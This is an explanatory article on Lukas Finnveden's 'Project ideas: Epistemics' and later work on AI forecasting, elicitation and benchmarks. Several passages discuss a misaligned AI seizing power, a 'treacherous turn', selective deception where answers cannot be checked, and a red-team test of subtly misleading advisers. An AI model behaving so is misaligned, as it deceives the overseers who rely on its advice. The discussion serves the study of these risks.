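# Lukas Finnveden's "Project ideas: Epistemics": its proposals, its priorities and what came of them

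## What does the post argue, and why did Finnveden think the work could not wait?

*Project ideas: Epistemics* lists proposals for using artificial intelligence to help people reach correct and well-considered beliefs on important questions. Lukas Finnveden, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, published it at the start of January 2024. "Epistemics" covers how people and societies form their beliefs, and how accurate and well-reasoned those beliefs are. Finnveden expects AI to play a large part in shaping beliefs soon if it keeps improving, and thinks people still have some influence over whether it mostly informs or misleads them.

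Finnveden calls the list "very incomplete", and many of its entries are a sentence or two long. His main argument comes before the list, where he explains why people should work on this now even though much better AI may be only a few years away.

### The author and the series

Finnveden took a computer science degree at KTH in Stockholm, worked as a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and then joined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI and lists him as an affiliate. According to his own profile, he is now at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In October 2021 he co-wrote a related post, on developing and governing AI that does not lie, for LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.

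The post appeared in four places within three days. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) is dated 3 January. The post went up on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, on 4 January with a link to Finnveden's Substack newsletter, and on LessWrong on 5 January.

"Project ideas: Epistemics" is one of a series of four lists that share an introduction. The other three cover governance during explosive technological growth, the sentience and rights of digital minds, and backup plans for misaligned AI together with cooperation between AI systems. All four assume that transformative AI, meaning AI able to automate almost all economically relevant tasks that people do, may arrive within about ten years. They also leave aside alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. According to the introduction, Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making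 Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), most of the projects would be worth doing even if alignment were guaranteed to succeed.

"Few of the ideas in these posts are original to me," Finnveden writes in the introduction, and the list on epistemics opens by thanking Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, for many of its ideas. Shulman gave his own version in a July 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He described how trustworthy AI advisers could change government, and gave COVID-19 as an example of a disaster that credible advice might have averted. The list is probably best read as an organised account of ideas that several people were already discussing.

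### Three hopes and three fears

Finnveden's first hope is that people could become far more confident that an AI investigator wants to find the truth and report it honestly than they can be with a human expert. On contested questions, readers have to wonder what a human expert would like to be true. Finnveden thinks greater confidence in AI's motives would let people hand over difficult investigations with less fear of deceit. He grants that in some cases this will take significant progress on alignment, which depends partly on other people's work.

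Finnveden's next argument is about the cost of gathering evidence. Societies already reach some agreement where the evidence is overwhelming. On harder questions, nobody has assembled evidence that strong because it would take too many skilled people too long. Cheap AI labour could make that work feasible.

His third hope, repeated testing, supports the other two. Researchers can choose what data a model learns from, which they cannot do with a human expert, so they can ask it questions whose answers it has never seen, score the replies, change one thing and try again. Finnveden suggests varying the model's architecture, its training curriculum, the software built around it, the rules of thumb it reasons by, and the way several AIs interact. An ambitious version would ask a system that has seen only data up to 2020 to predict the events of 2030. If a system keeps answering unseen questions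 correctly, that suggests that its investigations lead to true conclusions and that it reports them without much bias. The same experiments could also show which intuitions to rely on when there is no decisive evidence.

Good scores are weaker evidence of honest motives than of competence. A system with something to gain from deceit could answer every checkable question truthfully and mislead people only where nobody can check. Nobody can check the answers to many of the questions on which Finnveden most wants advice, such as those about ethics and the behaviour of AI more advanced than any yet built.

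Among the dangers, he puts persuasion first. He expects AI to become significantly better at it than humans, partly because a widely used model talks with people all over the world and its developer can train it on those conversations. People's beliefs might then depend less on what is true and more on what those who control these systems want them to believe.

The second fear concerns the natural defence against the first, which is to let AI assistants select what people read and hear. People will probably do this, and may need to. But some will ask their assistant to shield them from views they now find reprehensible, a few of which may be correct, and so will lose the chance to change their minds. A community could also pressure its members to adopt such a filter without admitting its purpose.

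Finnveden is least sure of the third. Until now, people who wanted influence have needed fairly accurate beliefs, since badly mistaken groups tend to lose out. Once AI can make all the decisions, a group's own beliefs could become less accurate without the group losing power. He notes that the pressure to be accurate was never strict, since religions have posited many false things and still spread, sometimes to their adherents' advantage. He says only that he finds it hard to rule out that this pressure mattered.

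### Why the advice has to come early

Finnveden's case for urgency starts from the claim that very few people want a misaligned AI to seize power. If one does so anyway, he reasons, the most likely explanation is that somebody underestimated the risk. Excellent and trusted analysis would prevent some of those mistakes, and AI could help design the treaties and monitoring systems that a worried government would want. He would like the same help with the subjects of his other lists, including the treatment of digital minds and how nations could coordinate an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement.

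In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024), Finnveden gave a rough estimate of the benefit. He wrote that his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he thought people would hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about takeover risk. (A person is well calibrated if the things they call 20 percent likely happen about a fifth of the time.)

This estimate assumes that beliefs have already improved, a much larger change than any single project could be counted on to achieve. It also depends on his view that most takeover risk comes from "unforced errors". If governments and companies would see the danger clearly and race ahead anyway, each afraid of losing to a rival, the reduction would be smaller.

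Finnveden suspects that, by default, good advice may arrive too late to inform the decisions it is needed for. Creating frightening technologies seems to him to have better feedback loops than working out what policy should do about them, and current AI methods rely on strong feedback. A trainer can tell within seconds whether a program runs or crashes, but a recommendation on arms control may take ten years to prove wise, and people will still disagree about whether it was.

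In Forethought's August post, Finnveden adds three more differences between building technology and understanding the world. Building technology is better suited to precise mathematical models, divides more easily into specialised parts, and arouses less political bias, whereas understanding the world means combining messy evidence from many fields. He allows exceptions to all of these. But if the pattern holds even roughly, AI will get good at causing the problems before it gets good at advising on them, unless people work to change that order. Doing so would be a form of differential technology development, which means speeding up helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones.

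### Why early choices might last

The argument so far would justify hurrying only for some years. Finnveden also thinks that early choices could determine how well people reason for a very long time, though he calls this claim less solid than the claim that AI will matter for epistemics.

One way is that people use their existing judgment to decide which sources and methods to trust, so if it gets bad enough they may no longer recognise a better method. They may instead choose whichever method lets them keep their current views. The risk is especially high in ethics, which has few objective standards that could correct them. Someone who had followed a bad line of deliberation to its end might see nothing wrong with it.

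Institutions take years to earn trust, so one that people ought to rely on in the 2030s would do well to start building its track record right away. The first to fill a niche may also hold a semi-permanent lead over later competitors.

Finnveden calls one of the mechanisms a veil of ignorance, a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society before knowing their own place in it. On many controversies, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favour, so for now people may agree that a method is reliable and deserves weight. Once the method has given its answers, those who dislike them have a reason to deny its reliability.

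For example, suppose two parties disagree about whether a large increase in the minimum wage would destroy many jobs. Someone proposes that an AI system first estimate the effects of past increases whose results it has not seen, and that both parties give serious weight to its forecast for the new increase if it does well. Each party is 80 percent sure of its own view, so it expects a sound method to support that view with about 80 percent probability. If a favourable forecast counts as +1 and an unfavourable one as −1, each party expects 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 from the deal, so both accept it even though only one of them can be right.

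Then the forecast predicts heavy job losses. For the party that wanted the increase, the expected +0.6 has become a certain −1. If the party were first asked to accept the method now, it would refuse and find reasons to call it biased. The veil doesn't stop the party from backing out, but it makes doing so more embarrassing, because the party has to explain why a method it publicly endorsed last month is now worthless.

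The opportunity also shrinks, topic by topic, as people learn what AI tends to answer. Both parties can ask a chatbot the question before they sign, and a party that thinks it knows which way the models lean will not agree to be judged by them. This is a reason to act soon, and perhaps also to doubt how much of the opportunity remains.

In the follow-up, Finnveden also says he can picture frontier AI companies working steadily on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results with other institutions, but can just as easily picture them putting nearly all their resources into technical research. Because both futures seem plausible to him, he thinks present choices might determine which one happens. This is thin evidence, and he adds that both may seem plausible only because of his own ignorance.

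### Two objections

If AI will soon be much better at this kind of work, people could leave the problems for it to solve later. Finnveden counts this among the best arguments against working today on many of the questions in his series. He answers that nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyse a problem before or after it has the capabilities that cause that problem, so people should work now on making it capable of the analysis sooner. He accepts much of the objection, since he would rather improve AI's ability to answer the questions than have people answer every one themselves.

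The objection has since become stronger in one respect. Forethought's 2026 *AI for AI for Epistemics* takes it up by considering what happens when AI systems do most of the work of building epistemic tools. Anyone willing to use enough computing power will then be able to build strong versions quickly. According to *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the quality of the underlying models was the central bottleneck two years earlier but had become much less of one, and many useful tools could probably run on existing models. A tool that takes a team a year to build today may therefore bring little benefit beyond a head start. The objection is much weaker against the arguments from reputation and the veil, because AI labour cannot produce a ten-year track record in a month or restore people's ignorance of what the AI will say.

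The other, more awkward objection is that Finnveden wants AI advice on whether AI is misaligned, and a misaligned AI should not be trusted to give it. He concedes in a footnote that anyone worried about misalignment should also trust AI advice less, but describes two situations in which it could still help. Developers may have aligned systems at one level of capability while worrying about more capable ones, so the weaker systems can advise on the stronger. Or people may have good grounds to trust a system's ordinary behaviour, or its answers on points they can spot-check, while still fearing a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until betrayal would be to its advantage.

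The first situation is a real answer only while the weaker system understands the stronger one well enough to say something useful about it. The second is less reassuring, because a system planning such a turn would have every reason to reassure people about that possibility. In the August post, Finnveden proposes a test in which a hostile team trains AI advisers to be as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers see whether the people who take the advice notice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, he writes, developers should assume that a scheming AI could fool them too, about the medium and long term and probably about rare high-stakes events in the near term. A good result would be encouraging, but how much would depend on how skilled the hostile team was at misleading people.

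### The argument as restated in 2026

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) covers much of the same ground and sorts the harms by whether anyone intends them. Some could arise without intent: the world may change too fast for people to follow, plausible but false material may pile up faster than anyone can verify it, and people who rely on AI to think for them may lose the ability to do it themselves. Others are deliberate: automated propaganda, campaigns to discredit the institutions and tools that help people understand events, and surveillance that punishes unwelcome opinions. Surveillance is not among Finnveden's three fears. The reputation argument also appears in reverse, as a concern that an early but flawed tool could win trust first and then be hard to displace.

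The larger addition explains why problems might not correct themselves. Text written by today's models, including its errors, becomes training data for their successors, and the behaviour of early systems shapes what users expect and will pay for. In the past, two things limited this kind of self-reinforcing change: distorting a society's beliefs took many willing helpers, and people had time to adapt to new methods of deception. AI can replace the helpers and can change those methods faster than people adapt. Forethought expects that beliefs could well end up much better or much worse than they have been historically. It adds that runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement, though its researchers have not explored this question deeply.

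People well outside this circle now share the concern about these harms. Thirty researchers, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, signed *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which treats advances in AI as a threat to humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

Finnveden proposes three kinds of remedy: better technology for finding the truth, trust in the AI systems that deserve it, and laws against bad persuasion.

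## Which projects did he put first, and by what criteria?

The January 2024 post does little to rank its projects. Its summary on Forethought's site lists "a couple of favorite projects": creating an organisation that uses AI to investigate important questions, and developing and advocating legislation against bad persuasion. Finnveden doesn't rank these two or explain why he chose them. Most of the other entries are informal notes that, as he warns in the introduction to the series, need more thought before anyone could start on them. Many headings have tags for the skills a project needs, such as machine learning, governance, survey work or advocacy, to help readers find projects that suit them.

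The amount of detail he gives a project doesn't show how much he favours it either. For example, he isn't sure what the legislation he favours should look like. It is easier to see why he favours the organisation, because he connects it to his arguments about timely advice, reputation and the veil of ignorance.

### Elicitation over capability

In January, Finnveden argues for only one general criterion, and it applies to technical work, which includes neither of his favourite projects. He prefers projects that improve elicitation to projects that make models more capable. Elicitation means getting a model to use its latent capabilities for its users' purposes. A latent capability is something the model could do, whether or not its users can yet get it to do so. In an example from Forethought's August 2024 follow-up, an AI that learns to predict the stock market might develop powerful methods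 and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only projected prices.

His main reason is that a misaligned model could probably use all its latent capabilities to try to seize power, including those its developers never managed to elicit. Making models more capable therefore adds to the danger, while better elicitation lets people use more of the abilities models already have. They can judge the risk better because they know what a model can do, and they can use it to supervise other AI systems or advise on policy.

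One objection is that people will also use better elicitation to speed up AI research, and so get models with larger latent capabilities. Finnveden accepts that this is a real drawback, but considers it indirect. Better reasoning would also prevent some of the unforced errors he fears, and he thinks it would not bring dangerous models much closer, because developers can quite likely build them by fairly straightforward scaling and tinkering. Because of the objection, he would still target forecasting, which is useful and neglected, and avoid coding, which companies already have strong incentives to improve.

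This reply is weaker if research itself depends heavily on good judgement. A commenter on Forethought's 2026 article *AI for AI for Epistemics* argued that much of the hard part of a research project is working out what the problem is, what people already know about it and what they can infer, so a general improvement in AI's epistemics might raise its capabilities just as much. The commenter doubted that the trade-off was one for one. In the follow-up, Finnveden expects work on forecasting to both raise capabilities and improve elicitation. He thinks it will leave somewhat fewer capabilities that people cannot elicit, though he is not certain.

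Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes weighing such cases by comparing the benefit of having a tool sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if not building it slightly delayed AI progress as a whole. Automating negotiation would probably have a tiny effect on the overall pace, but automating research in one field may well help to automate it in others. By this reasoning, a narrow forecasting system looks fairly safe to build, while a general improvement in AI's judgement is harder to assess.

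### The goals of the follow-up

In August Finnveden starts from three goals and then looks for projects that would serve them. One goal is good norms for AIs that do original research rather than only report what others have found. He wants little censorship of their results, openness about how they reached them, and enough independent checking that people of any political view can find a technically competent institution they trust to vouch for the methods. For example, groups with different politics might each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the systems tend to agree.

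Another is good norms for AIs that communicate knowledge, chiefly by answering people's questions. These norms should make it easy for AI to spread true information and hard for it to persuade people of falsehoods. Evaluators could let people discuss a subject with an AI and then test them on related questions. If people systematically did worse after the conversation, the AI might be misleading them even if every sentence it said was true.

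The remaining goal is high epistemic capability relative to other capabilities, and Finnveden makes the comparison in three ways:

- how well AI can persuade people of true things, compared with how well it can persuade them of anything at all;
- how useful it is for understanding and predicting the world, compared with building new technologies;
- how much of its knowledge developers can put to use for their own goals, compared with how much the AI could use for its goals.

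He had some encouraging evidence on persuasion from an evaluation in which models of the time seemed significantly better at convincing people of truths than of falsehoods. The comparison between developers' goals and the AI's is a new form of his January criterion, and in August he gives a reason for it that would hold even if no AI ever tried to seize power. It is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. As he had argued in January, building technology also gives clearer feedback than judging its dangers. If people can direct AI only towards what they can measure, they will get plenty of persuasion and new technology but less of the understanding they need to handle them.

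Finnveden comes closest to ranking the projects when he gives his "current take" on different kinds of work. Competent direct efforts on either set of norms "seem great" to him. So does work on scalable oversight, which means methods such as debate between AIs that help people judge AI answers they could not check alone. He is more guarded about building and refining systems for forecasting and strategic analysis, because the gains may not last.

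Yet the follow-up dwells mostly on technical projects. Finnveden explains that this is an accident of how he came to write it, and that he does not think work on norms and trust is less important. The technical projects seemed "somewhat more 'shovel-ready'". Both of the projects he favoured in January concern norms, and the follow-up does not lower their priority.

### Tests for technical projects

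Finnveden thinks it is easy to improve AI's epistemic capabilities for a short while, but expects that much of this work won't matter after a couple of years. To find projects that last, he relies partly on the AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. For example, a team in 2024 might improve a forecasting system by making the model follow fixed steps, such as looking up how often similar events have happened. Finnveden expects later systems to move back and forth between such considerations without a set order, which would make the fixed steps useless. He would prefer to work on ways to turn large amounts of computing power into training data.

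He would also leave to industry the work it will do better. Companies have huge incentives to make agents that can work for longer on a task, and to learn how to train models on data that other models have written. Both advances would help AI forecasters a great deal, so he wants people on epistemic projects to stay in close touch with those doing that work, perhaps by working at the same companies.

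Work that fails to last may still have indirect value. Demonstrations and benchmarks can show AI companies and governments what is coming, so that they invest, demand transparency and start developing norms earlier. They can do this even if a method stops working on later models, or if richer competitors eventually displace the organisation that built it. Finnveden is only "somewhat" in favour of this approach, because people may base their expectations on a general impression of how clever the models are and ignore a specialised demonstration.

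Another bad sign is that forecasting with explicit probabilities never caught on widely among human professionals. Finnveden guesses that the practice helps, but not enough for an outsider who adopts it to beat experienced insiders, and that professions change their habits slowly. He expects the practice to spread more easily with AI, since developers already score AI numerically and its other advantages will eventually give people strong reasons to switch to it.

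Suppose a funder uses the tests together to decide which one of three things Finnveden mentions to fund: software that writes and resolves forecasting questions automatically, better general-purpose agents, or automated reviews of medical trials.

The question-writing software does well. With more computing power it can write more questions, which researchers can use to train and test models. An early prototype would also show people what a mature science of AI forecasting might look like. Finnveden's main concern is that 2024 models might not be quite good enough, and that the job might be much easier with the next generation of models. The funder should perhaps ask whether to start now or in a year.

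Better agents would also make good use of computing power, and would improve AI's research and forecasts. But the largest AI companies are already building them, so the funder's money would make almost no difference. Better agents also do badly by January's criterion, because an agent that is better at everything has more latent capability of every kind, including dangerous kinds.

The medical reviews fail for a reason that none of these tests covers. Finnveden wants "ambitious epistemic assistance", meaning AI doing large amounts of intellectual work that could become extremely valuable at scale, such as flexible policy analysis or working out how a threat might unfold. A tool could be perfect at finding and combining randomised trials without making anyone's overall strategy much better. A hospital might reasonably rank this project first, but Finnveden is using a much narrower standard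 than doing good, which is whether a project would help with decisions about transformative AI.

Some work also needs to start soon. Researchers can test an AI on past events whose outcomes it has not seen, a method known as past-casting, but most people already know how past events turned out. Experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth must therefore use questions about the future, which may take years to score. These experiments are one of the two leading examples in Finnveden's summary, along with the mass production of forecasting questions.

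### What the market will supply anyway

A reader of the January post had asked which kinds of AI for epistemics the market would supply and which it would neglect. The reader pointed out that OpenAI's customers already value accuracy and hate invented facts, and that the search company Perplexity cites sources in its answers. An altruistic project needs a way to outperform such competitors.

Finnveden accepts this point in his rule about leaving industry's work to industry. The rule settles easy cases such as agents, but it is less help with forecasting, which is useful to investors as well as to governments. He called forecasting neglected in January 2024, but by 2026 Forethought's article on automated tool-building described investors as probably already willing to fund it. The commenter who worried about capabilities was also hopeful about the market, expecting businesses to want correct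 systems more than pleasant ones.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* that so much money and talent is going into AI because many opportunities are still open. Extra effort might speed up a fashionable or obviously profitable application by only weeks or a few months, but it might speed up one that is harder to envision or less well rewarded by many months or even years. They think even a small gain could matter if a protective capability then arrives before the danger it protects against. These figures are guesses, and nobody can be sure in advance that the time gained will come when it is needed.

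The market might also cancel the gain from a charity building a tool, because the company that would have built it may do something else, and progress then returns to its old path. Forethought answers in the appendices that the return could take a year or two, and recommends work that the market rewards poorly or that depends on human participants, which automation will not speed up as quickly.

### How the priorities changed

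Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt refer readers to Finnveden's follow-up for more on epistemics, but they treat epistemic tools as one of three groups, alongside tools that help people coordinate, such as automated negotiation, and tools against particular threats, such as pandemics. They estimate that around 30 percent of people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should already be focusing on speeding up applications like these, and epistemics would get only part of that share.

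Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's priorities differ from Finnveden's in two respects. He is wary of improvements that the next generation of models will make obsolete, whereas they think one is still worth making if it helps during a critical period. They also think many people will find it easier to contribute by building tools than through politics, because builders can work in parallel while political campaigners compete to influence a few important decisions. That counts somewhat against legislation, one of Finnveden's two favourites, although a law can bind a company that would never adopt a tool voluntarily.

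The larger change came in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published on 1 April 2026. Forethought's author page for Owen Cotton-Barratt lists Finnveden as co-author of the piece, so the new priorities are partly his own. The two expect that as AI takes over research and development, building the tools will become easy, at least for anyone with enough computing power. They expect it to be harder to get people to trust the right tools, and to make sure the tools lead to the truth on questions whose answers nobody can readily check.

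Forethought's article therefore puts more weight on persuading AI companies, governments and large philanthropic funders to use computing power for epistemic tools. It also recommends collecting data that takes human time to produce, such as recordings of researchers' discussions or examples of wise decisions, because cheap AI labour may not speed this up much. Organisations with good motives and little money could publicly evaluate other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own.

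Their priorities now vary with the kind of tool. They worry least about forecasting, since predictions can eventually be checked against events, and the most useful investment there may be in models trained only on data from before a strict cut-off date. For tools that track misinformation, they worry most that a flawed one will win trust early. They still favour getting early versions into use where adoption is the main obstacle, reasoning that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway.

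Automated conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy, worries them more. People are poor judges of whether a new distinction clarifies a problem or merely feels satisfying, so training an AI on their approval could make it persuasive without making it right. Self-play, in which AI systems improve by working against one another, might help, but only if researchers have some reason to believe that the process leads towards truth.

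A commenter on Forethought's article asked why the authors did not present the problem as a need to solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. One of them replied that they were aiming for measures that help somewhat, and that things might turn out fine through a mix of those measures and luck. The commenter worried that the head of an AI company could read the article, miss the part about luck and push ahead. The author replied that they had no plan that would predictably give high confidence, and doubted that even solving metaphilosophy would be enough, since people might not care about doing philosophy well. The commenter answered that progress in the philosophy of mathematics and science had made many more people care about doing those subjects well.

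## Have the proposals to make AI better at finding the truth been carried out?

Of Finnveden's technical proposals, forecasting has the clearest results, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Forethought's January 2024 list suggested starting with existing language models and events that happened after their training data ends. Some of this was under way by Forethought's August follow-up. The forecasting website Metaculus had launched a contest for bots, and Open Philanthropy had paid the company FutureSearch to develop tests. The best AI systems were then clearly behind the best human forecasters but are now roughly level with them, at least on fairly short-range questions about ordinary events.

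Researchers usually score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A person who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Overstating confidence makes the average score worse. If events of some kind happen 80 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 0.8 will average 0.16, while one who claims certainty will average 0.20.

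### ForecastBench and its human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasted two guesses about when AI would match the top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two. Nine months later, the institute reported that AI had probably matched the top forecasters.

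The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes two kinds of question. Software creates "dataset" questions by applying templates to published figures such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from four forecasting platforms. Teams can enter systems that search the web, combine several models or use extra training. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

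In July 2026, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute calculated how often luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one it observed if a system were really just as accurate as the superforecasters. The figure was 41 percent for Cassi, 16 and 15 percent for xAI's entries, and 14 percent for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 percent before they call a difference real, but a higher figure doesn't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

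Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first time the institute had seen a model do so. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events, whereas looking up figures helps with dataset questions.

The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions the 2026 systems answered. It warns that this estimate grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

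Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects to this baseline. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and keep revising their answers. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the complaint seems fair. Cassi's system is itself a kind of team, and a new round would not fix the problem if the humans again worked alone.

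Its other complaint, that AI systems may be copying the markets, matters more for Finnveden's purposes. According to Good Judgment, the institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was shown. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying a good price is a sensible way to win a tournament, but it doesn't help with questions that nobody trades on, which probably include most of those Finnveden wants advice on.

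### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season, so its baseline isn't out of date. In spring 2026 it also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, though the bots could still look for market prices elsewhere.

Its score compares the probabilities that two teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave 72 percent to an event that happened and the professionals gave 80 percent, the bots score 100 × ln(0.72 / 0.80), or about −10.5. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

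*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professionals. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer. The first score means that they gave the actual outcome roughly 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, and the last means roughly 0.3 percent less. Luck could easily explain the remaining gap and the small change since spring. Good Judgment had pointed out that Metaculus's professionals led every contest "by a large margin", but they no longer do.

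The bots had scored −8.9 in late 2024, so they fell further behind the professionals before they caught up. They are level with professionals only when Metaculus combines the forecasts of the best bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### Forecasts for sale

Several companies now sell AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7 percent. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent, depending on how she read the question. These forecasts are similar but could all be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040. A team of human superforecasters would have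 cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks, so FutureSearch's system provides the cheap investigation that Finnveden hoped for, at least for questions of this size.

Researchers outside the forecasting world have also started to use such systems. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which presents forecasts and written reasoning from FutureSearch, Preseen and a third company, Mantic, alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community.

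Some of the companies' advantage comes from better elicitation, the kind of progress Finnveden prefers. Preseen's bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and bots. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot that Metaculus built from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a news search finished 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Preseen may have used a stronger model as well as better software, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap.

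In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that a bot was leading the summer Cup on 20 August. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that the companies are only about six months ahead of ordinary chatbots. If that is right, much of their software is the kind of improvement that Finnveden expected the next generation of models to make unnecessary.

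### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Finnveden thought forecasts would be even more useful if they were conditional on events that people can affect. For example, a government deciding whether to sign a treaty could use forecasts of what will happen if it signs and if it doesn't. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional forecasts around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional was. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. They were working on a new benchmark, with results due in a few months.

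Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose that warning signs about AI appear in one year out of five. In those years the risk of a serious accident is 20 percent if governments pause AI development and 30 percent if they don't. In other years it is 3 percent with a pause and 5 percent without, so a pause lowers the risk in both cases. But suppose governments pause in 80 percent of the years with warning signs and only 10 percent of the others. Most pauses then happen in the riskier years, so the overall risk is about 14 percent given a pause and 6 percent given none, which makes pausing look harmful.

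A forecaster can correct for this by making separate forecasts for years with and without warning signs. Ten such yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people but manageable for AI. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works.

Forecasts about cause and effect are difficult to test because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts events 30 to 210 turns later. For causal questions, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing (such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury) and play on. They can then score forecasts for both versions.

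The causal tests are only demonstrations so far. On ordinary questions about the game, nine models had average Brier scores from 0.220 (GPT-5.1) to 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), so at least one did worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. The models made almost no mistakes about turn 60 itself, so they could read the reports. These were not the newest models, and civilisations that follow fixed rules may be a poor guide to human politics.

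*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses the same kind of question and gives a more specific reason for concern. More capable models made worse forecasts where growth was faster than linear and might suddenly change course. In an example Lee and colleagues give from it, a model assigned a 10 percent chance to treasury outcomes falling below certain levels, but in its longest-range forecasts about half of them did.

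AI development may be such a case. Alexander writes that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in November. Some experts doubt that forecasters are especially weak here. But Finnveden wants forecasts mainly for decisions about AI, and good scores on elections and share prices are limited evidence that AI can supply those forecasts.

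### Testing AI on the past

Past-casting uses events that are already over, so researchers don't have to wait years to score a forecast. FutureSearch had built a past-casting benchmark by 2025. The main difficulty is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model, so it can appear to predict something it already knew.

Leakage is hard to prevent because a forecaster needs to read the news of the time, and websites often revise old articles. Finnveden suggests checking whether a page appears in older copies of the web, reading its metadata, or having an AI guess its date. Dating an article too early is the worse mistake because the article may then reveal the answer, while dating it too late only leaves the model with less to read.

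His more ambitious idea was to train a model on text in date order. The model would always be predicting text newer than anything it had trained on, which would give it a huge amount of forecasting practice. Developers could also add explicit forecasting questions during training and score its answers. Copies saved at different points would give researchers a series of models whose training data ended at different dates.

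Finnveden was unsure whether training a model on text in date order would make it less capable. He wanted small trials first, because developers would be reluctant to find out on an expensive model. He also saw a conflict when developers train a model on the same text more than once, because they would want to spread out the repetitions but also finish with each period before starting the next. Because dating old text may be too hard, he suggested that developers start recording the dates of new text as they collect it.

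Several teams have taken the simpler route of training models only on text from before a fixed date. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a family of such models, partly for research in finance, where a model that has read about a crash can't fairly be said to predict it. *DatedGPT* (2026) does something similar with yearly cut-offs. It compares its models with others that have roughly one to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards.

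In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913. They had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and other modern additions from scanned books. An earlier model by another team, with a 1930 cut-off, could still name the person who was US president in 1936.

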